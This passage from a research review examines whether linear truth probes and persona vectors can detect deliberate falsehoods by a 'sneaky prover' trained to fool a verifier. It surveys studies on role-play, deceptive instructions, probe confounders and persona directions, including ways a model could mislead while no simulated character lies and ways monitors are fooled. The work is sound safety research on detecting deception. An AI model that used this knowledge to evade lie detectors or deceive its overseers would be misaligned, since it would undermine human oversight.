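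Pandey's work also shows that two behaviors can share components without sharing a direction. Many of the heads active for factual errors were also active when the models agreed or disagreed with opinions that have no right answer, but the resulting direction was almost at right angles to the one for factual errors. So finding the same heads active in a prover's two roles would not establish that both roles use the same lie signal.

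### What opposite rewards might do

Prover–verifier training is also a form of post-training, and it rewards the two roles for opposite outcomes. It might therefore make the model represent sneaky lies differently from helpful ones, as chat training may have done with sycophantic lies. This is an inference from chat training, and nobody has measured the effect in a prover.

The push might not be strong. The reward depends only on the final answer and the verifier's score, so a prover can earn it without changing how it represents falsehood. Kirchner and colleagues also restarted their prover from its original weights in every round, which gives the two roles less time to diverge.

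The closest evidence comes from the secret-bit game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, where some models learned to lie to rivals through rewards and others were instructed to. An initial comparison on Llama-3.1-8B suggested that rewards and instructions had different internal effects, but the instructed model also lied less reliably. The difference disappeared in pairs from other model families that lied equally reliably. In both models of each pair, a truth probe trained on ally trials scored 0.000 on rival trials. By this measure, rewards had no effect beyond that of an instruction, at least in a game with one-token answers.

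The timing of the change may matter more for a prover. In three training runs on Llama-3.1-8B, the probe at the final layer failed only when the model was close to lying on every rival trial, and the truth could still be read from the middle layers. If a prover behaves the same way, a comparison of its roles could depend heavily on the layer and the stage of training.

Kim and Lee's open translators would allow a direct test of whether the signal moves during training. An experimenter could fit a probe and an eraser before training, freeze both, and apply them after each round alongside newly fitted ones. If the frozen probe got worse while the new ones stayed accurate, that would indicate that the signal had moved. To find out whether opposite rewards cause the movement, the experimenter would need a second model with the same two prompts and the same amount of training, but rewarded for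 correct solutions in both roles.

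## Whether a model playing a role still represents the truth

The tests described so far assume that when a sneaky prover gives a wrong answer to a problem it can solve, it still represents that answer as false. The sneaky prompt might change that representation. In the flatmates' paint problem, if the prover writes that each flatmate owes $100 while its activations represent the sentence as false, a truth probe would detect the wrong answer. But if the prompt makes the model represent $100 as true while it plays the sneaky character, the probe would miss the error.

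### A name that changes the answers

Mallen and colleagues tested this on their models that answer correctly for Alice and incorrectly for Bob. In the addition task, the model judges whether a sum is correct. When the name is Bob, it has learned to accept only sums whose first digit is one too high, such as 34 + 21 = 65.

The researchers trained linear probes only on Alice's prompts, where the model's answer matches the truth, and tested them on Bob's prompts, where the two can differ. In the middle layers, the probes mostly still tracked the truth. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the AUROC gap between untruthful and truthful answers, and 75% when it was trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones. Transfer was less predictable in later layers.

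In the addition task, the model needs the correct sum to apply Bob's rule, so it isn't surprising that it still represents the truth. Judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another is a more telling task, because Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never". The model could therefore ignore the true answer when the name is Bob. Yet on the hard questions the probe recovered 86% of the gap, compared with 81% for addition. A sneaky prover is in a similar position to the model in this task, since it can often write a wrong solution without working out the right one.

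Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labelled falsehoods. It learns the usual pattern of probe scores on Alice's easy questions and flags departures from it. The detector separated Bob's prompts from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, but the test compared names rather than true and false answers, so it only shows that the detector can distinguish the two roles.

### Characters from earlier centuries

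The name "Bob" gives the model no worldview to adopt. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used characters whose false beliefs are well documented: ten historical people, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they collected 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 that the character would have rejected, on similar topics. Every statement in both sets is false, so a difference between the sets reflects the character, not whether the statements are true.

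The researchers induced the characters in four ways, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct:

- a system prompt describing the character
- up to 32 biographical questions and answers that never name the character
- persona fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character
- character training, in which the model learns to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character's worldview, and then trains on the character's descriptions of itself

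The system prompt was enough to make the model identify as the character in every test.

They trained truth probes on 1,600 simple statements and put the scores on a common scale:

$$z(x)=\frac{s(x)-\bar s_{\text{false}}}{\bar s_{\text{true}}-\bar s_{\text{false}}}$$

$s(x)$ is the probe's score for statement $x$, and $\bar s_{\text{false}}$ and $\bar s_{\text{true}}$ are its average scores for known falsehoods and truths, so $z$ is 0 for a typical falsehood and 1 for a typical truth. The shift is the change in $z$ after the intervention. Fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction, so they trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model.

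For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on bad medical advice until it showed emergent misalignment. They then measured the shift on "historical-evil" falsehoods, which deny atrocities or praise the people responsible.

In the behavioural tests, the researchers insert a falsehood as if it were the model's earlier reply, then either challenge it ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") or ask a question whose answer depends on it.

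| Training of Llama-3.3-70B | Shift of falsehoods towards true | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, the model spoke as the character but seldom defended the character's mistakes when challenged, often retracting them while staying in character. It did not retract everything that was challenged, as it defended true statements from the character's era 64.9% of the time. The probe scores partly matched this behaviour. The model defended about 7% of falsehoods that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above.

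The other rows of the table need more care. The +0.12 for character training is how much further the character's beliefs moved than the falsehoods the character would have rejected. It comes from layer 30, where the researchers found that a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on chat-formatted statements. At layer 56, where the probe passed this check and where they measured emergent misalignment, the difference was +0.20. It was +0.04 with the original model's probe, and +0.39 with that probe's scale reset on the trained model. So character training does seem to move the representation of truth, but by an uncertain amount.

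The behavioural figures for emergent misalignment cover 13 kinds of statement, including harmless ones such as statements about the capital of France. The misaligned model defended falsehoods of every kind at high rates, but the probe shift was concentrated in the historical-evil statements. Much of the model's defence of falsehoods therefore can't come from a change in how it represents those statements.

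Sturgeon and colleagues also point to how far the truth direction rotates. The cosine between the old and new directions was 0.97 after persona fine-tuning (layer 30) and 0.58 after emergent misalignment (layer 56). At layer 56, the cosine was 0.82 after persona fine-tuning and 0.40 after character training, so character training rotated the direction further than emergent misalignment did. Rotation alone does not distinguish playing a role from a deeper change.

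The system prompt is the method most like a sneaky prompt. In a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, it moved the character's false beliefs towards true by only 0.03 more than it moved the falsehoods the character would have rejected, and the difference was positive for only 9 of the 15 characters. The models represent what a character would believe, but apparently along a direction different from the truth direction. A probe separated the character's beliefs from the rejected falsehoods with 95.2% accuracy, and its cosine with the truth direction was −0.003. Low cosines are weak evidence by themselves, as the comparison of weighted and ordinary cosines showed, but the truth probe also gave both sets of falsehoods similar low scores.

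The main limitation is that the probe reads each statement in the user's message, so when the model plays Darwin, the statement about the aether comes from someone else. Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results with the statement in the model's own turn, but the experimenters still supplied the text, whereas a sneaky prover chooses its own false statements.

### Falsehoods the model writes itself

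*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* collects 8,916 answers that three models generated themselves: Llama-3.3-70B and Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The models played 15 personas, including real-world types such as an astrologer, fictional characters such as a wizard from Harry Potter, and historical ones such as a medieval physician. Most of the prompts are a single short sentence, such as "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist." They name or describe a character but don't tell the model what to answer. For each question, the dataset pairs a persona's false answer with the default assistant's true one.

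The researchers count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently answers, even if the persona would agree with the contradicting answer. This definition suits a safety test because the user receives the same misinformation whatever the model represents as true, but it does not settle whether the persona's answer is insincere.

In shared-persona prefill, the version described earlier, both answers follow the same persona prompt, so a probe can't succeed by detecting the prompt. But three other properties now favour the false answer, and the researchers built a separate test for each.

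A model is usually most likely to give the true answer, so a probe trained on true and false statements may learn likelihood instead of truth. The test to distinguish them is a quiz in which wrong answers earn points and most earlier answers are wrong. When the next question is whether 11 is prime, the false answer "No" is more likely than the true answer "Yes".

A probe meant to detect truth may instead detect agreement with the current character's beliefs. In one test item, the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with her, so neither 42 nor 13 breaks an instruction.

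**Instruction compliance.** Developers train models to answer honestly, so a false answer usually also breaks a rule. In the bracket test described earlier, however, the wrong answer is the one that follows the formatting rule.

The table gives each probe's AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers tested eight earlier probes and also adapted one of them to chat format, so the table has nine rows besides their own.

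| What the probe was trained on | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as assistant replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True facts after honest or dishonest instructions, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
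| True facts after honest or untruthful instructions, principal component | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| The reply to a follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
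| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe, with forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Only one earlier probe passes the compliance test, and it ranks answers in the wrong order in two of the other columns. The remaining eight score below 0.4. On Llama, then, these probes mostly rate the answer that follows the formatting rule as the honest one.

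This does not fully explain the failures under the persona prompt. In Llama, the probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt scores 0.032 for compliance but 0.901 on the personas. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passes all three confounder tests almost perfectly, yet scores only 0.171 when both answers follow the persona prompt. A rule about brackets may differ internally from an instruction to be a flat-earther, and the researchers expect to find further confounders. The weaknesses also vary between models, so a prover experiment would have to run these tests on the prover. For example, the probe that scores 0.032 for compliance in Llama scores 0.989 in Gemma 3.

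### Separating truth from what the prompt favours

The researchers also inserted the same two answers after the default assistant prompt, where the true answer is the likely and compliant one. On these answers, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 after the assistant prompt and 0.328 after the persona prompt. The new probe scored 0.978 and 0.976.

A simple model can separate the part of a probe's score that follows truth from the part that follows the prompt. Let $G$ be the gap between the average scores of true and false answers, in standard deviations. Suppose that truth contributes $T$ to the gap under both prompts, and that everything the prompt favours contributes $R$, with opposite signs under the two prompts:

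$$G_{\text{assistant}} = T + R, \qquad G_{\text{persona}} = T - R, \qquad \text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{G}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

The two AUROCs give $T\approx1.4$ and $R\approx2.0$ for the "Did you lie?" probe, and $T\approx2.8$ and $R\approx0.03$ for the new probe. These values are rough because the AUROCs are averages over 15 personas and the calculation depends on $R$ being equally large under both prompts. But they still show that the same network contains one direction that reverses with the role and another that barely changes. An experimenter who tried only the "Did you lie?" probe would wrongly conclude that Llama's representation of truth follows the character.

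The new probe is stable because of its training data. Two-thirds of the examples are simple true and false statements, with and without "not". The rest have a system prompt that requires a wrong answer. In one example, the model must always answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers insert both "Yes" and "No" as replies and label "Yes" as honest. The false answer is both compliant and likely, so a probe that relies on either cue fails on these training examples.

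Training on these forced-answer examples raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000. It also raised the persona score, measured with both answers placed after the persona prompt, from 0.885 to about 0.976. The compliance result is unsurprising because the training data resembles the test. The persona result is stronger evidence because none of the training prompts describes a character. It also partly answers the earlier objection that a probe trained on several datasets may only add up signals specific to each one, since such a probe would be unlikely to work on a medieval physician persona.

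Its weakest results are on fictional characters. With both answers after the persona prompt, it scored 0.892 on the Harry Potter wizard in Llama and only 0.693 in Gemma 3. The researchers suggest that the training text describes these fictional worlds so extensively that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real one. If so, a sneaky prover's false steps should be easier to recognise than a wizard's claims about winged horses, because the prover is only asked to get a sum wrong and has no fictional world to draw on.

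### Features that switch with the instruction

A deceptive instruction can also produce internal changes that look like a change in how the model represents truth but may only reflect the instruction. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave models factual statements and asked them to reply "True" or "False". They tested the models with an instruction to be honest, an instruction to be deceptive, and a neutral prompt that mentioned neither. On simple statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly 97% of the time under the honest prompt and 10% under the deceptive one. Mistral-7B, however, was still correct 92% of the time when told to deceive.

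Linear probes could predict the model's reply from the activations just before it, under all three prompts. In Llama, the probes did best at around layer 14 of 32. Long and colleagues infer that the model keeps the factual signal and reverses its answer in later layers.

That may be right, but the probes cannot show it. If the model always reverses its answer, a probe for the planned reply is a truth probe with its sign flipped, and the researchers trained a separate probe for each prompt. A better test would be to train a probe on the honest prompt and apply it unchanged under the deceptive one, as Mallen and colleagues did with Alice and Bob.

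The researchers also compared average SAE activations under the different prompts. In Llama, the honest and deceptive averages diverged most sharply between layers 10 and 16, while the honest and neutral averages stayed close throughout, with cosine similarities above 0.95. The divergence appeared even on varied, noisy statements, where a plot of the two main directions of variation did not separate true statements from false ones.

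They then selected the features that changed most and described some as flipping between truthful and deceptive instructions. One feature at layer 16 was active almost only under the honest prompt, and one at layer 32 was active mainly under the deceptive prompt. Each layer has its own autoencoder, so these are two different features rather than one that changed meaning.

The averages include both true and false statements. A feature that stands out in them responds to the instruction, but the comparison does not show that it marks a falsehood. In a prover, such a feature would identify the sneaky role even when the sneaky solution was correct. Long and colleagues also did not switch any features on or off, so it is unknown whether these features help produce the false replies.

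In *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025) require the model's written reasoning to acknowledge the truth before departing from it. But their deception vectors also come from contrasting prompts, so the vectors mix the role the model is playing with the falsehood of its output.

### When the truth direction follows the conversation

The strongest evidence that a model's representation of truth can change with the role it plays comes from longer conversations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a factuality probe on Gemma 3 27B, using yes-or-no questions with nothing else in the prompt. When they then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers, the probe scored wrong answers to new science questions higher than right ones.

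This reversal could come from compliance, since the prompt asked for the wrong answer. The researchers therefore trained another probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, much like the forced-answer examples in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They replayed a conversation in which an AI gradually claims to be conscious, and another in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras and finally calls itself a god.

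The new probe's scores for general facts, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, stayed roughly stable, but the ranking reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation. Scripts from other models had similar effects, so the model didn't need to have written the conversation itself. A science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

This seems to conflict with the persona results, where a similarly trained probe still worked on the topics the personas disputed. Context length may explain the difference, because the personas came from brief prompts and answered one question each. The topics also differ. Whether an AI has subjective experience is disputed, and developers train models to answer such questions in a particular way, whereas a vast amount of training text supports the claim that the Earth is round. These differences explain the chakra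 conversation less easily. Opposite-day training may also have removed compliance from the probe but left persona belief or some other cue.

A false step in a sneaky solution is more like a claim about a conversation's topic than a general fact. A sneaky prover could therefore represent its own false quotient of 3.25 as true while still representing 2 + 2 = 5 as false, especially further into a long solution that builds on the quotient. An experimenter can test this by scoring the quotient where it first appears and again where the solution uses it, then comparing those scores with the score for an unrelated false sum inserted into the same solution.

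### What a sneaky prompt does to a probe

In the sneaky role, compliance, likelihood and persona belief can all interfere with a truth probe. The prompt requests a wrong solution, so writing one is compliant. A dishonest character would also write one, even without believing it. Rewarding the prover for wrong solutions also makes them more likely.

A probe that tracks compliance will therefore rate the sneaky role's lies as honest and its accidental right answers as deceptive. The same probe could perform very well in the helpful role, because a false solution there breaks the instruction. In the simple model above, the probe's ranking reverses in the sneaky role whenever $R > T$.

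Training one probe on all four combinations of role and correctness, using a prover version of the forced-answer data, would avoid this. Testing the probe on prompts it wasn't trained on, such as a plain request for a wrong answer, would show whether it had learned correctness or just the two roles.

Together, the results suggest that one signal of falsehood persists in both roles, while other signals change with the role. This is evidence against a strong form of the persona-switch hypothesis, in which a brief prompt replaces what the model represents as true. The compliance hypothesis explains how many existing probes behave, but the new probe's results show that it does not fully account for the activations. These studies leave the separate-representations hypothesis largely untested, because none of them compares a persona's falsehoods with knowing lies told by the default assistant.

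A shared signal of falsehood is also weaker than a shared signal of deception, because a model could represent a sentence as false whether it is playing a novelist or a liar. It might still be enough for an overseer to flag a solution that the prover represents as wrong, whichever role the prover is playing.

### A reinforced role may go deeper than a prompted one

Most of this evidence comes from prompts or short fine-tuning runs, whereas a prover receives rewards over many problems. The difference between persona fine-tuning and character training suggests deeper training can begin to change what a model represents as true. The amount of training might matter too, but the evidence is inconsistent. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained models to play Ada Lovelace, raising the number of examples from 4,000 to 7,049 increased the shift in Llama from −0.03 to +0.17 but reduced it in Qwen from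 +0.07 to −0.05.

Prover training also differs from character training in that it rewards a sneaky prover only for persuading the verifier, not for believing its own flawed solution. There are two further reasons to expect only a limited change from prover training. Rewards had no more effect than an instruction in the secret-bit game, and Kirchner and colleagues used restarts between rounds.

But training against a verifier creates a problem that none of the role-play studies has. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that truth probes may partly track how plausible a statement is. The training makes the sneaky role's flaws more plausible, so such a probe could miss more of them each round even if the prover's representation of truth didn't change.

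An experimenter could separate these effects by scoring the same set of false solutions after every round, under both prompts. Because the wording of these solutions would stay fixed, any rise in their scores would have to come from a change in the model. If their scores stayed low while newly written sneaky solutions scored higher, the flaws in the new solutions would probably be better disguised. If the fixed solutions' scores rose only under the sneaky prompt, training would have strengthened the sneaky role. If they also rose under the helpful prompt, rewarding the sneaky role would have changed what the prover represents as true outside that role.

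## Measuring a role with persona directions

A brief prompt seems to leave much of a model's representation of truth in place while changing other signals. One of those signals may be the model's role. Researchers can measure a role with a persona direction, which separates the activations of one simulated character or trait from those of another. In a prover, such a direction might show how far the model has shifted toward the sneaky role, even when its prompt assigned the helpful one.

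### The recipe for a persona vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) set out the standard recipe in *Persona Vectors*. It starts with a trait, such as evil or sycophancy, and a short description of it. Researchers use the description to produce pairs of opposed system prompts, questions that could bring out the trait, and a rubric for a judge model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which adapts the recipe to models without chat training, uses five pairs of prompts and 20 questions for each trait, and keeps another 20 questions for testing.

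The model answers every question under both kinds of prompt. A judge then scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, because a model can ignore its instructions or produce nonsense. *Persona Matters* (2026) keeps only answers that score at least 50 on both. The experimenter averages the activations over the tokens of each remaining answer and subtracts one group's average from the other's:

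$$v^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x\in D^+}\bar h^{(l)}(x)-\frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x\in D^-}\bar h^{(l)}(x)$$

Here $D^+$ holds the answers that show the trait, $D^-$ holds the answers that don't, and $\bar h^{(l)}(x)$ is the average activation at layer $l$ over the tokens of answer $x$.

The vector depends on both sides of the contrast. *Steering at the Source* (2026) includes some of its prompts for evil, and one pair contrasts "Use deception and cruelty as tools in your responses" with an instruction to be honest and kind, so a vector for evil is partly a vector for deception. For sycophancy and hallucination, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) contrasts prompts for the trait with prompts that just ask the model to be helpful, much as a prover experiment would contrast the sneaky role with the helpful one.

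Adding one of Chen and colleagues' vectors to a model's activations induces the matching behaviour. The activations also move along that vector when a system prompt, a few examples in the prompt or further training brings out the trait, so an experimenter can monitor the trait by measuring the activations' component along the vector. This monitoring suits a prover, whose roles come partly from a prompt and partly from rewards. Steering can add less to traits that a model already shows. In *PERSONA* (2026), larger steering coefficients strengthened most traits, but traits such as dependability were near their maximum before any steering.

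Vectors for different traits can overlap. *PERSONA* finds strongly negative cosines between vectors for opposed traits. The extraction method makes this likely, because reversing the prompts reverses the vector. A single vector can also combine several features. When Chen and colleagues broke the evil vector into SAE features, they found features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. Two traits could share some of these features and differ in others.

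Two vectors with a small overlap can still have similar effects. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models with vectors for general roles, including a sceptic and a judge. Vectors for selected roles reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a vector built specifically for sycophancy in a Gemma model, and 98% as much in a Qwen model. Their cosine similarities with the sycophancy vector were low, and the paper concludes that the vectors are geometrically separate but that this does not show they work through distinct mechanisms.

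Two existing traits roughly match the two ways a prover can mislead. One hallucination prompt in *Steering at the Source* instructs the model to sound authoritative regardless of what it knows, which is what a helpful prover does when it bluffs through a problem it can't solve. The evil prompts are closer to the sneaky role. An experimenter could measure both kinds of wrong solution along both vectors before building new vectors. Even if sneaky solutions moved only along the evil vector and helpful bluffs only along the hallucination vector, the two roles might still share a signal that neither vector captures.

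### How a model arranges its characters

To study how a model's characters relate to each other, which single traits don't show, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped 275 roles in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in *The Assistant Axis*. The roles ranged from lawyer and gamer to ghost and leviathan. The models answered the same 240 questions under five system prompts for each role, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge labelled each answer as fully in role, somewhat in role or not in role. The researchers averaged the activations for the fully and somewhat in-role answers separately, so some roles produced two vectors.

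They then looked for the directions along which the role vectors varied most. The leading direction was almost the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and other theatrical characters were at the other. The model's default character, the helpful assistant, was very close to one extreme of this direction but well inside the range of roles on the other directions.

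Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of all the fully played roles. They tested it by steering:

- When they pushed the models away from the assistant end, the models more readily took on other identities. Qwen, told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, said that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.
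- When they pushed the models towards the assistant end, the models gave fewer harmful answers to prompts that used a character to get around safety training. Without steering, those prompts succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time.

A gentler intervention, activation capping, acts only when the model strays too far from the assistant end:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\ 0)$$

where $v$ is the axis and $\tau$ is the lowest value allowed. If $h\cdot v$ is above $\tau$, nothing changes. With the best settings, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks, one of which consists of grade-school mathematics problems.

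A sneaky prover may not leave the assistant end of the axis. Its task is to sound like a patient tutor, and "tutor" is among the five roles most aligned with that end in Llama. Requests for bounded, technical tasks also tended to keep the models in their default character, while emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature drew them away. "Saboteur", perhaps the mapped role nearest to a sneaky prover, stands out in Qwen on the third direction, next to hackers and spies.

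Distance from the assistant is also a poor measure of intent. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant in Qwen, but playing a demon led to more harmful answers. Across roles, position on the Assistant Axis correlated only moderately with later harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). Finding a model's helpful and deceptive roles at the same point on the axis would therefore show only that they are equally assistant-like.

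### A deception in which no character lies

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a fuller account of the idea that a model simulates characters. It argues that language models learn during pre-training to be "predictive models that are capable of simulating diverse personas". The personas come from real people, fictional characters and AI systems in the training text. Post-training then refines one of them, called the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. Marks and colleagues compare the language model to an author and the Assistant to a character in a story.

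This account gives some support to the shared-representation hypothesis. Marks and colleagues expect a model to represent a deceptive Assistant much as it represents deceptive humans in the pre-training text. If a prover's two roles are both characters who knowingly mislead, both should use the same representation of deception from pre-training, regardless of the rewards they received in later training.

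But the account also allows deception without any such representation. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two characters, Alice and Bob (unrelated to the names in Mallen and colleagues' experiment). Alice knows about events up to 2025, Bob only up to 2020. Developers train the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a version of Alice who knows what happened and pretends not to. It could also learn to play Alice in general and switch to Bob when someone asks about the Olympics. Bob's denial is sincere and Alice never answers the question, so "no persona is ever lying", even though the system as a whole withholds information it has.

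A prover could learn the same trick. To earn a reward for a wrong answer to the flatmates' paint problem, it could play a tutor who knows that each flatmate owes $75 but writes $100, or a pupil who is bad at division and sincerely answers $100. A detector of lying characters would flag only the tutor. Playing the pupil is a special case of the persona-switch hypothesis, and it is troublesome because the new character is not the dishonest one that the sneaky prompt describes.

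The model may still represent the pupil's answer as false, even if it doesn't represent the pupil as lying. An author who makes a character say that water boils at 50°C normally knows that it doesn't, and Mallen and colleagues found that they could mostly still read the truth from their models when the models gave Bob's wrong answers.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI system's behaviour its characters explain. They discuss the possibility that training adds a simple mechanism for choosing between characters, with a kind of goal that none of the characters has. They also expect that much more post-training could create goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from any character. A prover's training rewards whatever fools the verifier, so it could in principle encourage either such a mechanism or such behaviour.

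### Averaging over deceptive characters

If deceptive characters have something in common, averaging over many of them should reveal it. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tested this on Llama 3.2-3B with eight deceptive personas, including a spin doctor, a gatekeeper and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, including a fact checker, an archivist and a whistleblower. Each persona had two versions of its prompt and answered ten questions about situations that tempt a person to omit something, such as what to include in a project handover when past decisions look bad.

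The average activation over a persona's answers, at layer 14, is that persona's vector. If $a_1,\dots,a_8$ are the vectors of the deceptive personas and $b_1,\dots,b_7$ are those of the honest ones, the contrast direction is

$$d=\frac{a_1+\cdots+a_8}{8}-\frac{b_1+\cdots+b_7}{7}$$

(Mahadik and Skapars first subtract the average of all the personas from every vector, but this average cancels out here.) A new response gets the score $z\cdot d$, where $z$ is its average activation. The method needs no labelled lies, so the direction can't reflect the quirks of a particular set of lies.

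Averaging works because it shrinks whatever is peculiar to one character. Suppose that each persona's vector contains a peculiar part of length $L$, and that these parts point in unrelated directions. With one persona on each side, the peculiar parts leave a residue of length $L\sqrt2\approx1.41L$ in the contrast. With eight against seven, the residue is

$$L\sqrt{\tfrac18+\tfrac17}\approx0.52L$$

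A contrast between one sneaky prompt and one helpful prompt lacks this benefit. Averaging also doesn't remove a feature that all the deceptive personas share and the honest ones lack, even if it has nothing to do with lying. For example, all eight of Mahadik and Skapars' deceptive personas mislead by controlling what they disclose, and they may share a guarded way of talking.

Mahadik and Skapars tested the approach on five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets. For sycophancy, they built a separate contrast from sycophantic and blunt personas. Without further training, the contrast directions separated harmful from harmless responses with some success. They also trained probes on only three numbers per response, its components along the three directions in which the persona vectors varied most. For most pairs of datasets, these probes transferred better than probes trained on the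 full activations, though some were less accurate on the dataset they were trained on.

The gains were largest where the ordinary probes had transferred badly. The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, and probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them. The persona directions narrowed this gap. A direction built from both deceptive and sycophantic personas also helped probes transfer from one behaviour to the other.

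Some of the test sets were tiny, the smallest having 22 examples. An AUROC of 0.7 on a set that size has a standard error of about 0.11. A second set of tests on Llama 3-8B gave broadly similar results, but Mahadik and Skapars treat it as secondary evidence because they had designed the persona directions around the smaller model's responses.

### When lies and honest replies use the same words

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on much larger models and harder lies. They rebuilt Mahadik and Skapars' contrast for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested it on Liars' Bench, which includes a dataset of false denials of dangerous knowledge that had reversed the rankings of other probes. At layer 20, the layer used for the benchmark's own probes, the contrast scored an AUROC of 0.148 on these lies, so it mostly ranked honest replies as more deceptive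 than lies.

Al Zami and colleagues point out that 125 of the 139 lies in this dataset deny knowledge, whereas the original deceptive personas lie by controlling what they disclose. They therefore added ten roles: four that deny knowledge they have, three that are sincerely ignorant, and three that plainly state what they know. The extended contrast scored 0.882 at layer 20 and 0.912 at layer 40, the middle of the network.

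The improvement came mostly from the wording of the replies. A rule that ignores the activations and only checks whether a reply denies knowledge scores 0.916 on this dataset. A contrast built from the ten new roles alone flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, but none of the honest replies that claimed knowledge.

Al Zami and colleagues scored 1,000 random directions on the same data, and the central 95% of their AUROCs reached 0.926. Random directions can score this high because the two groups of replies differ so much in wording that many directions separate them. Neither the extended contrast's 0.912 nor the original contrast's 0.593 at layer 40 is therefore evidence of a deception signal. The low score at layer 20 also shows how much the reversal depended on the layer.

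The researchers then restricted the test to replies with identical wording. For Llama, 78 lies and 112 honest replies consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." Whether one of these replies is a lie depends only on whether the model knows the answer.

They built a "knowledge direction" for this case from questions whose answers the model knows and questions that nobody can answer, such as unrecorded details of real places. Claude Opus, a model from Anthropic, wrote 60 questions of each kind. The researchers inserted the same denial after every question and subtracted the average activations:

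$$\hat v_{\text{know}}\propto \bar h_{\text{known}}-\bar h_{\text{unknowable}}$$

Because the reply is always the same, its wording can't contribute to the difference. The table gives AUROCs at the middle layer. For Qwen and Gemma, the researchers had to rebuild a comparable set of replies from the raw data, and the Gemma replies share only their opening sentence.

| Model | Lies / honest denials | Original persona contrast | Extended persona contrast | Knowledge direction | Upper edge of the random range |
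|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78 / 112 | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 494 / 729 | 0.784 | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 435 / 128 | 0.504 | 0.518 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 34 / 85 | 0.484 | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The persona contrasts did no better than the best random directions on Llama and Qwen, but the original contrast beat them on Mistral. The knowledge direction beat the best random directions clearly on Llama and Mistral and narrowly on Qwen. It did not beat them on Gemma, but the 34 lies there are too few to draw a conclusion.

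The knowledge direction may not measure what the model knows, though. The lies and the honest denials answer different questions, and the direction could be responding to differences between the questions. A classifier given only the text distinguished known questions from unknowable ones 95% of the time. On Llama, an ordinary probe trained on instructed lies did about as well as the knowledge direction, at 0.779. Al Zami and colleagues say their result is consistent with a signal of what the model knows but doesn't establish one.

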